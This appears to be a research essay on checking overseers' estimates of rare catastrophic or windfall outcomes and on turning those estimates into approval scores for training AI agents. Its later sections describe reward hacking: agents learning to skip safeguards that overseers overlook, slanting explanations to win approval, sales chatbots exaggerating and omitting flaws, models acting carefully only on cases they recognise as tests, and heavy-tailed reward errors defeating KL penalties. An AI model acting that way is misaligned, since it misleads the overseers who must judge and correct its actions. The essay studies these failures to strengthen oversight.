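The obvious way to check an overseer's estimates is to compare them with what happens. Forecasters do this with a proper scoring rule, which scores probability forecasts so that people do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. A common one is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

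This works well for events that happen fairly often. Suppose one overseer correctly gives each migration a 1-in-2,000 chance of failure, while another says 1 in 5,000, low enough to make the migration worth doing. Whoever is closer to the observed failure rate gets the better Brier score. After 1,000 migrations there is a 61% chance that none has failed, in which case the second overseer beats the first, and someone who says failure is impossible beats them both. The correct overseer would need around 60,000 migrations to have a 95% chance of the better score. A firm that weights its overseers by their past scores could easily give the most weight to the one whose estimates of catastrophic risk are least accurate.

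### Judging forecasters only on disasters

Since most migrations provide so little evidence about who is right, a firm might decide to look only at the failures. Newspapers and courts do much the same. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after an earthquake in L'Aquila killed 309 people who had received no public warning. The country's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later. After the 2008 financial crisis, the press celebrated the economists who had predicted it.

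Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show what is wrong with this in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a well-informed forecaster could know and a part due to chance. A "perfect" forecaster reported the knowable part, an "unconditional" one always reported the long-run average, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to the perfect forecast, making it far too high.

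| Forecaster | Average squared error, all cases | Average squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist, who inflates every forecast, is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. Very large outcomes are usually due in part to chance, and the extremist's inflated forecasts happen to cover that part, which an honest forecaster is right to leave out. If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe therefore becomes a good strategy, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma.

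A firm that reviews approvals only after failed migrations will conclude that its best overseer is the one who objects to everything, while reviewing only the research projects that paid off will lead it to favor the one who championed every project.

Giving failures extra weight, instead of discarding the successes, has the same flaw. Suppose the firm multiplies the Brier score by 100 whenever a migration fails. An overseer who believes that the chance of failure is p then gets the best expected score by reporting

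100p / (100p + 1 − p)

If p is 1 in 2,000, that comes to about 1 in 21. The overseer would have to lie to get a good score, and an agent trained on those answers would never migrate anything.

The firm can, however, safely group cases by what the overseer forecast. For example, it can take every action to which an overseer gave at least a 1-in-100 chance of failure and check how many failed. The dilemma also weakens when outcomes are easier to predict. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster came out ahead even on the extreme cases once chance played a small enough part. An engineer who can test the backup faces a more predictable outcome than one who can only guess.

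### What average scores miss in the far tail

A proper score over all the cases avoids the dilemma but reveals very little about the far tail, even with unlimited data. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that for any proper scoring rule with finite expected scores, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution, provided that forecasts with heavier tails than the truth are allowed.

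The proof mixes a small amount of a heavier-tailed distribution into a correct forecast. For example, suppose the costs of failures follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 3. A forecaster reports this distribution correctly, except for adding a one-in-a-million chance that the cost comes from a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.9. Above a high enough cost, nearly all of the forecast's probability comes from the added distribution, so the forecast has a tail index of 0.9 and an infinite average cost.

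The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalizes forecasters by minus the logarithm of the probability density they gave to what happened. The mixed forecast implies an infinite average loss, while the true forecast implies a modest one. But the mixed forecast gives every outcome at least 99.9999% of its true density, so its expected penalty is at most about 0.000001 higher than the true forecast's.

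The reverse mistake matters more to someone overseeing catastrophic risks. If the true distribution is the mixture and the forecaster leaves out the heavy-tailed part, the expected penalty is again only about 0.000001 higher than for a correct forecast.

No scoring function makes the true tail index the uniquely best answer, so a firm can't get overseers to report it honestly by paying or training them based on how their answers score against outcomes. Asking for the whole distribution doesn't solve the problem, and *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that using several scoring rules together doesn't either.

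*Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin, 2023) argues that people have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from this. The same mixing argument applies to the variance, yet people still score ordinary forecasts. If the heavy part makes up a share ε of n cases, no method can detect it when nε is small. The paper argues that scores remain useful for the sizes of losses above a threshold, as long as the data include such losses.

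Both points seem right, and they suggest which estimates to ask an overseer for. A firm with 50 failures on record can score an overseer's estimate of the loss that 1 failure in 10 exceeds. It can also score expected shortfall, the average loss within a stated worst share of cases, if the overseer reports the loss at which that share begins. Brehmer and Strokorb note that such quantities behave better than the tail index. The firm can't use those 50 failures to check an estimate of the worst failure in a million.

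Squared error is the usual score for a point forecast of an average, but if the tail index is 2 or below, the variance is infinite, so every forecast has infinite expected squared error, including the correct one. The average squared error over any real set of failures is finite, but one or two enormous failures largely determine it.

The migration failures cost $40 million on average, with a tail index of 1.2. One overseer correctly forecasts $40 million, and another forecasts the median, about $12 million. The second forecast has the lower squared error whenever a failure costs less than $26 million, which is true of about 80% of failures. Over several failures, the second forecast has the lower total squared error if their average cost is below $26 million, which happens more than half the time in samples of five.

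### The dispute over forecasting tournaments

A firm might want to hire people with excellent forecasting records to judge rare outcomes. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, has long disagreed with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments identified the "superforecasters", about whether such records are evidence of skill at judging those outcomes.

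Taleb starts from the difference between an event's probability and its consequences. Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who tells his manager that the market will probably go up but has bet on a fall. The trader sees no contradiction, because a fall is unlikely but would be very large. An overseer who rejects a migration despite thinking it will probably succeed is reasoning the same way.

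Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put the difference in one equation. Let X be the loss, K a threshold, and P_K the chance that the loss exceeds K. The expected loss from cases above the threshold, G_K, is

G_K = K·P_K + ∫ P_x dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

The first term counts every loss above the threshold as exactly K, and the integral adds the amounts by which losses exceed K. For a Pareto tail, P_x = P_K·(K/x)^α, so when α is above 1 the integral equals K·P_K/(α − 1). With α = 1.2, the integral is five times the first term.

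In the migration example, the cheapest failure costs about $6.7 million. Multiplying that by 1 in 2,000 gives an expected loss of about $3,300, and the integral adds about $16,700, for a total of $20,000. Someone who forecasts the chance of a failure perfectly but multiplies it by the cost that defines a failure will approve a migration that loses money. The multiplier is also very sensitive to the tail index, rising from 2 at α = 1.5 to 10 at α = 1.1.

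The chance of a large loss can fall even while large losses add more to the expected loss. Suppose the tail index of failure costs drops from 1.2 to 1.1 but their average stays at $40 million. The share of failures that cost more than $20 million falls from 27% to 15%, but the amount those failures contribute to the average cost rises from about $32 million to $34 million.

Taleb and colleagues add that small errors in estimating a probability can produce very large errors in estimating the size of a loss. With α = 1.2, a tenfold error in the probability of exceeding a given loss produces a nearly sevenfold error in the loss estimated for a given probability. If the probability is uncertain and could be close to zero, the expected error in the size can be infinite.

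In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that their tournaments were never meant to describe tails. American intelligence agencies sponsored the tournaments to improve analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the organizers chose questions they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of resolving yes. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the superforecasting team's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than its competitors'.

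They also argue that the two programmes are complementary. Any alarm system that reduces missed threats by lowering its threshold will raise more false alarms. Better forecasters can catch the same share of threats with fewer false alarms, while Taleb's arguments concern how many false alarms society should accept to avoid ruin. In their illustration, catching 84% of real threats means raising false alarms in 50% of harmless cases with superforecasters and 67% with ordinary forecasters.

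Those figures come from questions about fairly common events. If only 1 case in 2,000 were a real threat, the superforecasters would do better than the others but would still raise about 1,200 false alarms for each threat they caught, compared with about 1,600. Tetlock and colleagues accept that the benefit of their methods may fall towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody yet knows how rare events must be for this to happen.

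The best argument from people who defend estimating small probabilities is that nobody can avoid it. If a rule required precautions against any possible ruin, anyone with a frightening story could block any technology. People who apply such a rule must therefore be deciding, at least tacitly, which stories are too improbable to matter.

Taleb and colleagues reject the proposal that the two approaches are complementary. Errors in a probability are limited because it lies between 0 and 1, whereas the loss may have no useful limit. They conclude that skill at predicting P_K provides no information about G_K. They also ask for proof that better probabilities help anyone, and doubt that refining the estimated chance of a conflict from 15% to 17% would change a military decision.

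The equation shows that Taleb is right about part of the dispute. A good record on yes-or-no questions doesn't show that someone can estimate the expected loss when losses are heavy-tailed, because the part those questions leave out can make up most of it.

For a Pareto tail with a known index, the expected loss G_K is proportional to the probability P_K, so doubling the chance doubles the expected loss. The claim of "no information" is therefore too strong. An overseer who could reliably tell a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 5,000 would be valuable even if someone else had to estimate the size of the loss. Tetlock's side has shown that people can learn to judge moderate probabilities well, but not that the skill extends to 1 in 2,000. The claim of complementarity is therefore plausible but untested at the probabilities an overseer would need to judge.

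### What the extinction tournament has shown so far

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers some evidence on whether forecasters' accuracy over a few years is related to their judgments of rare disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

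Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

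However, individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen. Someone who approves every migration benefits in the same way. Over a short record, the assumption that nothing unusual will happen is hard to beat, and the record can't show how much harm relying on it will eventually cause.

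Some forecasts of quantities were badly wrong even over two years. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. But both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI systems would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

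The institute found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. The two kinds of judgment may have little to do with each other, or 38 questions, on which the groups performed so similarly, may have been too few to reveal a connection. Either way, the firm can't yet use overseers' records on everyday questions to decide whose estimate of a catastrophe to trust.

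Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They suggest that people search more freely for evidence that confirms their views when feedback that could embarrass them is far off. An overseer who estimates a 1-in-2,000 risk may never get such feedback. The next large set of forecasting questions resolves in 2030.

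### Tail calibration

A firm can still run several checks, though each has limits. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Allen and colleagues extend this idea to the tail by separately checking forecasts of how often large losses occur and how large they are.

To check the overseer's estimates of how often large losses occur, the firm chooses a threshold, counts the losses above it, and divides that count by the sum of the probabilities the overseer gave to such losses. A ratio well above 1 means the overseer underestimates the risk. If the probabilities add up to 8 and 16 such losses occur, the ratio is 2.

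To check severity, the firm takes each loss above the threshold and uses the overseer's forecast to calculate the probability that a loss above the threshold would be smaller than that one. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are close to 1, the forecast tail is too light.

Allen and colleagues tested this on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. Two of their models corrected the raw forecasts in the same way but assumed different distributions. The lighter-tailed model scored about 1% better overall, but it clearly failed the tail checks above 10 and 15 millimetres, roughly the wettest 1% and 0.5% of cases. The model with the more flexible tail mostly passed them. A forecaster choosing by overall score would therefore have picked the wrong model for predicting floods.

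Even 0.5% of that data set is about 400 cases. The statistical tests treated every forecast as independent, but a storm can bring heavy rain to many stations on the same day, so these cases provide less evidence than 400 independent ones would.

An overseer's forecasts will have far fewer extreme cases. With 16 losses above the threshold, the frequency ratio is uncertain by about plus or minus 50%, just precise enough to reveal a twofold error. Observing 16 failures in migrations alone would take about 32,000 runs. But the firm can pool all the agent's actions, because each has its own forecast, and it can start with a lower threshold.

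Checking estimates of severity takes more data. Suppose an overseer thinks the tail index of failure costs is 2 when it is really 1.2. The overseer will then estimate the average cost of a failure at $13.3 million, a third of the true figure. With data from 50 failures, a standard test has only slightly better than an even chance of detecting the mistake.

An overseer can pass these checks without being able to tell a dangerous action from a safe one, because the checks only test whether forecasts are about right on average, up to the largest losses on record. Someone who gives every migration the same 1-in-2,000 chance of failure will pass if that is the overall rate, even if a few migrations without working backups account for all the failures. The firm can partly test for this by calculating the ratio separately for actions with and without a tested safeguard, but each group then needs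 about 16 failures of its own.

### Scores for a region chosen in advance

The firm can use tail calibration to assess one overseer at a time. To compare two overseers on large losses, it needs a score that emphasizes those losses without rewarding exaggeration.

Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, first shows how easily forecasters can exploit a careless choice of cases. Suppose that a weather agency compares two systems only on hours of heavy rain, which it defines as at least 20 millimetres:

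- If it counts the hours when 20 millimetres fell, each system should forecast as though heavy rain were certain.
- If it counts the hours when either system forecast 20 millimetres, one system can enter a forecast of exactly 20 to bring in an hour that it expects to win.
- If it counts the hours when one particular system forecast 20 millimetres, that system can forecast 19.9 and avoid every comparison.

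Taggart's solution is to keep all the cases and split the score itself. The firm fixes a threshold a before it sees any forecasts. Squared error then divides into a part for values below a and a part for values above it, and honest forecasts of the average do best, in expectation, on both parts. For a forecast x and an outcome y, the upper part is

| | Outcome below a | Outcome above a |
|---|---|---|
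| Forecast below a | 0 | (y − a)² |
| Forecast above a | (x − a)² + 2(x − a)(a − y) | (y − x)² |

The penalty in the bottom left cell removes the forecaster's dilemma. An overseer who predicts a huge loss that doesn't occur is penalized, and the penalty grows the further the forecast was above the threshold.

In a simulation with 10,000 cases, two systems had almost the same overall squared error, 4.14 and 4.02. The upper part of the score was 3.53 for one and 1.36 for the other, and the system with the higher upper part had the lower score in the lower part. About a third of the simulated outcomes were above the threshold, so the example shows that the method works with plenty of cases but doesn't show that it works for rare ones. Taggart also compared two real forecasting systems for heavy rain in Sydney over two years, when only about two dozen days would be expected above the lower edge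 of the chosen region.

The firm shouldn't use the squared-error version for the cost of failures, because the expected score is infinite if the tail index is 2 or below. Taggart also splits the scores for quantiles this way, and their expected values are finite as long as the average cost is. The overseer would then forecast, for instance, the cost that 1 failure in 10 exceeds.

As a rough guide, if one overseer scores better on 70% of the cases in the region, it takes about 25 cases to make luck an unlikely explanation. Even then, a single huge loss can dominate the average score. Passing shows only that one overseer is better than another in that region, and both may be poor. Weighting the score toward the region doesn't create information. In most of the tests that Lerch and colleagues ran, weighted scores were no better than ordinary ones at identifying the right forecast, and the plain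 logarithmic score often did best.

### Precursors and internal consistency

When disasters are too rare to count, the firm can score forecasts of the events that lead to them. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasts of small naval clashes could give early warning of a major war. They ask what a president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if advisers with good forecasting records had raised their estimate of the chance of a pandemic the following year from 1% to 10%.

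For the migration, the precursor is corrupted data. The firm would see 16 cases in about 800 runs, enough to catch an overseer whose estimate of the corruption rate is off by a factor of two. Passing shows that the overseer can estimate how often data is corrupted, but not how often corruption leads to a lost database. Precursors help less with windfalls, because an overseer may be good at predicting which ideas work in the laboratory but unable to predict which will sell.

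Some errors can be found without observing any outcomes, because the overseer's answers contradict each other. Taleb recalls an argument by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who treated a belief as the price at which someone would either buy or sell a bet. Anyone whose prices are inconsistent can lose money whatever happens.

Suppose an overseer puts the chance of losing the data through a faulty backup at 1 in 2,000, and the chance of losing it because the agent deletes the backup also at 1 in 2,000. These can't both happen, yet the overseer also puts the chance of losing the data in either way at 1 in 2,000. Based on these estimates, the overseer would pay $500 for each of two $1 million insurance policies, one for each cause, and would sell a single $1 million policy covering both causes for $500. Any payouts cancel, so the overseer loses $500 whether or not the data is lost.

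Firms can check whether estimates contradict each other by asking pairs of related questions. For example, the chance of losing more than $50 million can't exceed the chance of losing more than $5 million. An overseer who gives one migration a 1-in-2,000 chance of failing should put the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent migrations at about 39%. This check requires no past cases. A dozen or so pairs of questions are enough, and the firm can put thousands of pairs to an AI model.

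If an overseer's estimates fail a consistency check, at least one of the contradictory answers is wrong. Passing gives little evidence that the estimates are accurate, since an overseer who puts every risk at exactly zero would also pass.

### Planted cases

The most direct check is to give overseers cases whose true risk the firm already knows. Statisticians test their methods this way. Allen and colleagues drew a million outcomes from a distribution they had chosen, so they could confirm that their plots distinguished good forecasts from bad ones.

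The firm can create such cases in a simulated system where it sets the failure rates, like the one for trying out tail-focused questions, and mix them with real proposals. The overseer would get the usual kinds of evidence, such as logs and backup tests. The right answer is the estimate that evidence supports, even if it differs slightly from the rate the firm set.

Testing an overseer on planted migrations takes far fewer cases than waiting for real failures, because the firm can compare each estimate with a known probability instead of seeing only whether the migration failed. If an overseer's estimates typically miss by a factor of ten in either direction, about 45 planted cases would be enough to measure the overseer's average bias to within a factor of two. Detecting a twofold bias from the results of real migrations would take about 32,000 of them.

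Planted cases can also test whether an overseer responds enough to differences in the probability of failure. The firm writes two versions of a proposal, one with evidence for a failure rate of 1 in 500 and the other with evidence for 1 in 10,000, and gives them to different overseers or to separate sessions of a model. The estimates should differ by a factor of 20. If they differ by only a factor of three, the overseers are making too little use of the evidence. Varying the size of the worst loss would test whether overseers also respond enough to severity.

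Windfalls are harder to plant, since nobody can set the chance that an untried idea will work. The firm could use invented projects with stated chances at each stage, but that would test the overseer's arithmetic more than their ability to recognize a good idea.

Passing would show that an overseer can turn evidence about a known kind of danger into a reasonable estimate. The firm can't plant a danger that nobody has thought of, but it can ask people outside the team to design some of the cases.

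The planted cases could also change the judgment they are meant to measure. If one proposal in ten contains a serious hazard, overseers will come to expect hazards and judge real proposals more harshly. A model that can tell planted cases from real ones may also be careful only with the planted ones. The firm should therefore include many planted proposals that are safe, and check whether overseers who see no planted cases give similar estimates for the same real actions.

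## Turning the estimate into an approval score and training on it

Once overseers have estimated the probability and size of a rare outcome, the firm has to turn those estimates into a score for training the agent. The rule it uses to do this can reverse the decision even when everyone agrees on the estimates. The table shows the results of five rules for both examples, assuming that failure costs and research yields follow power laws with α = 1.2.

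| Rule | Migration | Research project | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full expected value | −$10,000, reject | +$200,000, approve | Protection against bad estimates |
| Expected value, counting no outcome as more than $50 million | +$1,000, approve | +$19,000, approve | Everything beyond the cap |
| Expected shortfall over the worst 1% of runs | −$2 million, reject | −$100,000, reject | Most worthwhile risks |
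| Veto if the chance of losing over $5 million is above 1 in 4,000 | Reject | No veto, so another rule must score it | Any weighing of risk against benefit |
| Fixed budget for trials with a small worst loss | Not eligible | Approve while the budget lasts | Windfalls that cost more than the budget |

### What each rule does to the two examples

Full expected value is easiest to check when each rare outcome has its own term:

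approval = ordinary result − (chance of catastrophe × average loss) + (chance of windfall × average gain)

The migration scores $10,000 − $20,000 = −$10,000, and the project scores −$100,000 + $300,000 = +$200,000. If a score changes, anyone can see which estimate changed it. This scoring rule is right when the estimates are right, but any mistake in them is trained into the agent. An overseer who puts the failure rate ten times too low will score the migration at +$8,000.

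A cap on the score limits the influence of a wild estimate. The arithmetic is the same as for a real limit on losses, so the cap must be above about $86 million for the migration's score to have the right sign, and above about $31 million for the project's. But when a cap applies only to the score, somebody still bears the rest of the loss. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of an agent that trades stocks. If its designers clip its rewards to a fixed range, it has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

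Expected shortfall looks only at the worst share q of cases. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use a formula for it that suits training. For an outcome Z, it is the largest value that any choice of threshold η gives to

η − (average of max(η − Z, 0)) / q

For the migration with q = 1%, the best threshold is $10,000. A failure falls about $40 million short of that threshold and happens in 0.05% of runs, so the average shortfall across all runs is $20,000. Dividing that by q, or 0.01, gives $2 million.

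With q = 1%, that division makes each failure count 100 times. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the method can multiply the weight of the worst cases by as much as 1/q, and examines what happens when some of the feedback is false. The firm would migrate only if the failure rate were below about 1 in 400,000. It would turn down a migration with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, even though the expected value of that migration is $6,000.

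A larger q makes the rule less cautious, and at 100% the rule becomes ordinary expected value. Liu and colleagues doubt that one value of q suits every use, so they trained a single language model that takes q as an input, which lets users choose q after training. The model performed about as well as models trained separately for each value.

However, their q selects, from the responses the model might write to a prompt, those that a reward model scores lowest. Each action has only one approval score, so if the overseer forgot the failed migration when scoring an action, looking at the worst 1% of scores won't correct the omission. The overseer has to work out the shortfall over each action's possible consequences.

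The loss that 1 run in 100 exceeds is a poor substitute for expected shortfall. According to *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), such quantiles often understate tail risk because they ignore anything more extreme. In the migration example, the result at that quantile is a saving of $10,000, so the measure would show no risk.

Expected shortfall has a counterpart for windfalls, the average over the best share of cases. *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the lower tail to avoid failures and the upper tail to look for novelty, and notes that pursuing the upper tail can reduce average performance. The best 1% of research projects gain $29.9 million on average. If only 1 in 2,000 projects succeeded, the best 1% would still gain $2.9 million on average, but the average across all projects would be a loss of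 $70,000.

For a veto, overseers need to estimate only the chance of a large loss, which is easier to estimate and check than its average size. But a veto ignores the benefit, so the firm would reject a migration that saved $1 million even though it would be worth about $980,000 at the same failure rate. It also ignores how far a loss exceeds the threshold, so a migration with a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 would pass even if failures cost $400 million on average. An agent could also get past the veto by splitting a migration into small steps, so the firm should apply the threshold to the whole plan.

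For windfalls, the firm can set aside a fixed sum for trials. With $2 million it can fund 20 research projects at $100,000 each, with about a 10% chance that at least one succeeds. Testing ideas in stages improves those odds. Suppose that the first $10,000 for each project pays for a laboratory test, that 1 idea in 10 passes, and that the firm spends the remaining $90,000 only on ideas that pass. The average cost per idea drops to $19,000, so the same budget covers about 105 ideas and the chance of a success rises to about 41%. The most the firm can lose is $2 million, however badly its overseers judge the ideas. That limit holds only if a trial cannot do any damage beyond its cost, so the migration is not eligible.

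### Catastrophes as a separate constraint

Christiano argues for handling catastrophes separately because they are so bad that nobody is willing to let them happen even once, so an agent cannot learn to avoid them by experiencing them. He proposes judging a training method by two numbers, the chance of a catastrophe and the total reward if there is none, so that a high reward cannot make up for a catastrophe.

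To train such an agent, a judge reviews a record of what the agent observed and did, and decides whether it made a catastrophically bad decision. The judge has to assess the decision and not just the result, because with enough bad luck any decision can lead to disaster. The judge can be a person or, for capable agents, a team of people and AI systems. Because the judge can assess invented situations, training can begin before the agent has acted in the real world. An adversary, which can be another AI system, searches for situations in which the agent makes a catastrophically bad decision, and each one it finds is added to the training data with a strongly negative reward. The main difficulty is that nobody can search every possible situation.

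A large penalty also makes up for unreliable overseers. If they give a score of −$10,000 when they notice the danger, they must notice it in more than half of reviews to stop the agent from learning to migrate. If they instead give a veto scored at −$1 million, noticing it in 1 review in 100 is enough. But wrongly vetoing a safe migration in 1 review in 100 is also enough to stop the agent from ever proposing it.

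*Online Learning 2*, which describes an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, combines both aims in one score, the reward minus a heavily weighted risk of catastrophe. If catastrophes are rare, an agent needs a great many examples to learn from this score. The proposed solution is to train the agent on cases that are more likely to go wrong, in simulation or under human judgment, and to cap the penalty.

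A cap does less harm with staged tests than in the migration example. If staged tests make failure 1,000 times as common, a $40,000 penalty has the same average effect as a $40 million loss at the natural rate. *Online Learning 2* proves that a nearly optimal choice under the capped penalty is also nearly optimal under the full one if a risk-free option exists and the trainers' guess about where catastrophes lie is partly right. It acknowledges that this guess may be very hard to make.

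*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) applies a related idea to language models. Ordinary sampling rarely produces the worst outputs, so the paper trains a second sampler to produce them more often.

The case for staying with expected value is that a constraint also involves a trade-off, but a less visible one. Almost every action has some chance of catastrophe, so the threshold has to be above zero. With a threshold of 1 in 4,000, the firm would refuse a $1 million saving at a risk just above it and accept a $1 saving at a risk just below it.

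Doing nothing can be dangerous too. Suppose the old system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing the same data at the same cost. Keeping it has an expected loss of $40,000, so migrating is worth about $30,000, but a veto based only on the migration's risk would block it.

The argument for a constraint is strongest when the average loss is unreliable or a loss would bankrupt the firm. If α might be 1 or below, the overseer may have no usable average to put in the score. A bankrupt firm cannot recover its losses from later savings, however good the odds were. Liu and colleagues add that a limit on average harm lets many very safe responses offset a few severely harmful ones.

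The overseer could reasonably veto actions that risk ruining the firm or seriously harming other people, and judge everything else by expected value. In both cases, the overseer should compare the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing.

### When tiny probabilities decide everything

Suppose someone asks for $100,000 for a project with a 1-in-a-billion chance of yielding $1 quadrillion. Its expected value after costs is $900,000, more than four times that of the research project, and the proposer can double that by inventing a larger yield. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. The same problem arises with losses. If a migration has a 1-in-a-billion chance of causing a $100 trillion financial collapse, the expected loss is $100,000, and by this reasoning the firm should never migrate anything.

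If the firm caps the value of any outcome at $1 billion, the quadrillion-dollar story is worth only $1, and the estimates for both running examples keep the right sign. But the proposer can inflate the probability instead. A 1-in-5,000 chance of $1 billion is worth $200,000 and sounds more modest. A cap on gains is easier to defend than one on losses, because a firm knows roughly how much it could collect, while harm to other people may have no such limit.

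Another answer is to ignore outcomes that lack evidence. The firm would still consider the failed migration, since it has records of corrupted data and has seen its backup fail, but it would ignore the financial collapse. If the firm accepted only past cases as evidence, it would ignore every new kind of accident until it had happened once. It should therefore also accept as evidence a mechanism that engineers can demonstrate or test.

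Ignoring every probability below a fixed cutoff is riskier. Suppose the firm ignores any chance below 1 in a million, and a migration can fail in 1,000 separate ways, each with a chance of 1 in 1.5 million. The firm would ignore all of them, even though the total chance of failure is about 1 in 1,500, which is worse than for the original migration.

The firm could instead discount estimates that have little support. Suppose that untested ideas succeed 1 time in 10,000, and that a proposer claims 1 in 200 for the research project. The overseer can average the two figures, weighted by the chance that the proposer is right. The project is then worth funding if that chance is above about 32%. This is a sensible way to handle ordinary optimism, but a fixed discount cannot stop the mugging. If the overseer divides every unsupported probability by 100, the proposer can multiply the claimed yield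 by 100.

The discount therefore has to grow with the size of the claim, and a fitted tail provides a way to set it. With α = 1.2, an outcome ten times as large is about 16 times as rare, so larger claims add less and less to the expected value. If the research project's yields follow the fitted power law, the chance of more than $1 quadrillion is about 1 in 800 billion. The proposer's figure of 1 in a billion is 800 times higher, so it needs correspondingly strong evidence.

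This doesn't work if α is 1 or below, because larger outcomes then add at least as much as smaller ones. For windfall stories, the trial budget also caps what the firm can lose on any one of them. The firm has no similar cap for catastrophe stories, and each time it believes one, it rejects an action and loses the savings that action would have brought.

### What training does with the remaining errors

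Even a good rule will leave some errors in the scores, and training amplifies their effect. The agent tries many variations of a plan, and the ones that overseers overrate get higher rewards and become more common.

Suppose the agent can migrate with or without making a new backup, which costs $2,000. With the backup, 1 migration in 10,000 loses the data. Without it, 1 in 50 does, because every corruption destroys data. The overseer sees the cost of the backup but overlooks the possible loss of data.

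| Plan | True value | Overseer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Migrate with a new backup | +$4,000 | +$8,000 |
| Migrate without a backup | −$790,000 | +$10,000 |

The agent gets a higher score for skipping the backup, so it learns to skip it. It doesn't need to intend harm or even know that the backup matters.

Developers often try to limit such drift by penalizing the agent for departing from the base model, which is the model as it was before this training. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(P/Q) over the agent's plans, where P is the agent's probability of producing a plan and Q is the base model's. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy gives each plan its base-model probability multiplied by e^(score/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

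If the base model skips the backup in 1% of migrations, the trained agent skips it in 36% when λ is $500 and in 97% when λ is $250. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives the general result that an error in the score enters the same exponential and so multiplies the share of overrated outputs.

An overseer who occasionally notices the missing backup can prevent this if the score reflects the full loss. Scoring the plan at −$790,000 in 1 of every 400 reviews is enough to cancel its advantage. If scores can't go below −$10,000, the overseer has to notice the missing backup in 1 of every 10 reviews. But as agents change their plans, the plans that survive will tend to be those whose dangers overseers notice least often.

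Explanations can make the problem worse. Farquhar and colleagues let an agent trained with MONA explain why its action is a good idea before it receives approval, but warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely. The agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval, so it could learn to dwell on a possible windfall and leave out a possible catastrophe. Persuading an overseer that a project's chance of success is 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000 raises the project's score from −$40,000 to +$20,000.

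Liang and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour develop in their shopping chatbots as they trained them on immediate feedback. The chatbots exaggerated or invented good features and omitted or played down bad ones. After training only on shopping conversations, they also did worse than the original model on general tests of truthfulness and related qualities, so the behaviour may spread beyond the training task. Playing down a risk that almost never materializes would probably be even easier for an agent.

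As a precaution, the overseer can score the plan before reading the agent's explanation, then require evidence for any change to the score. The explanation may still reveal a real danger or windfall that the overseer missed.

### Why a penalty for straying can fail

Kwa and colleagues studied rewards whose errors have a heavy tail. They write the reward U as the true value V plus an error X, and suppose that training maximizes the average of U minus a KL penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the agent close to the base model so that it won't find the outputs with the largest errors.

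The proof changes the base model's behaviour in just one way, by raising the chance that the reward exceeds some large threshold t to c/t. Since those rewards are all at least t, the average reward rises by at least about c. The KL penalty for this change is at most about

(c/t) × ln(1/P(U > t))

where P(U > t) is the base model's chance of exceeding the threshold. If rewards have a power-law tail, that logarithm is roughly α·ln t, which grows much more slowly than t. By choosing a high enough threshold, the agent can therefore gain as much average reward as it likes for almost no penalty. The same argument works for other heavy tails.

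Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value V has a light tail, a policy very close to the base model must have nearly the same average V. The agent's reward can then grow without limit while its true value ends up no higher than the base model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

If an agent convinces its overseer once in every 10,000 proposals that a worthless idea is worth $1 billion, its average approval rises by $100,000 per proposal, even though the other 99.99% of its proposals are unchanged.

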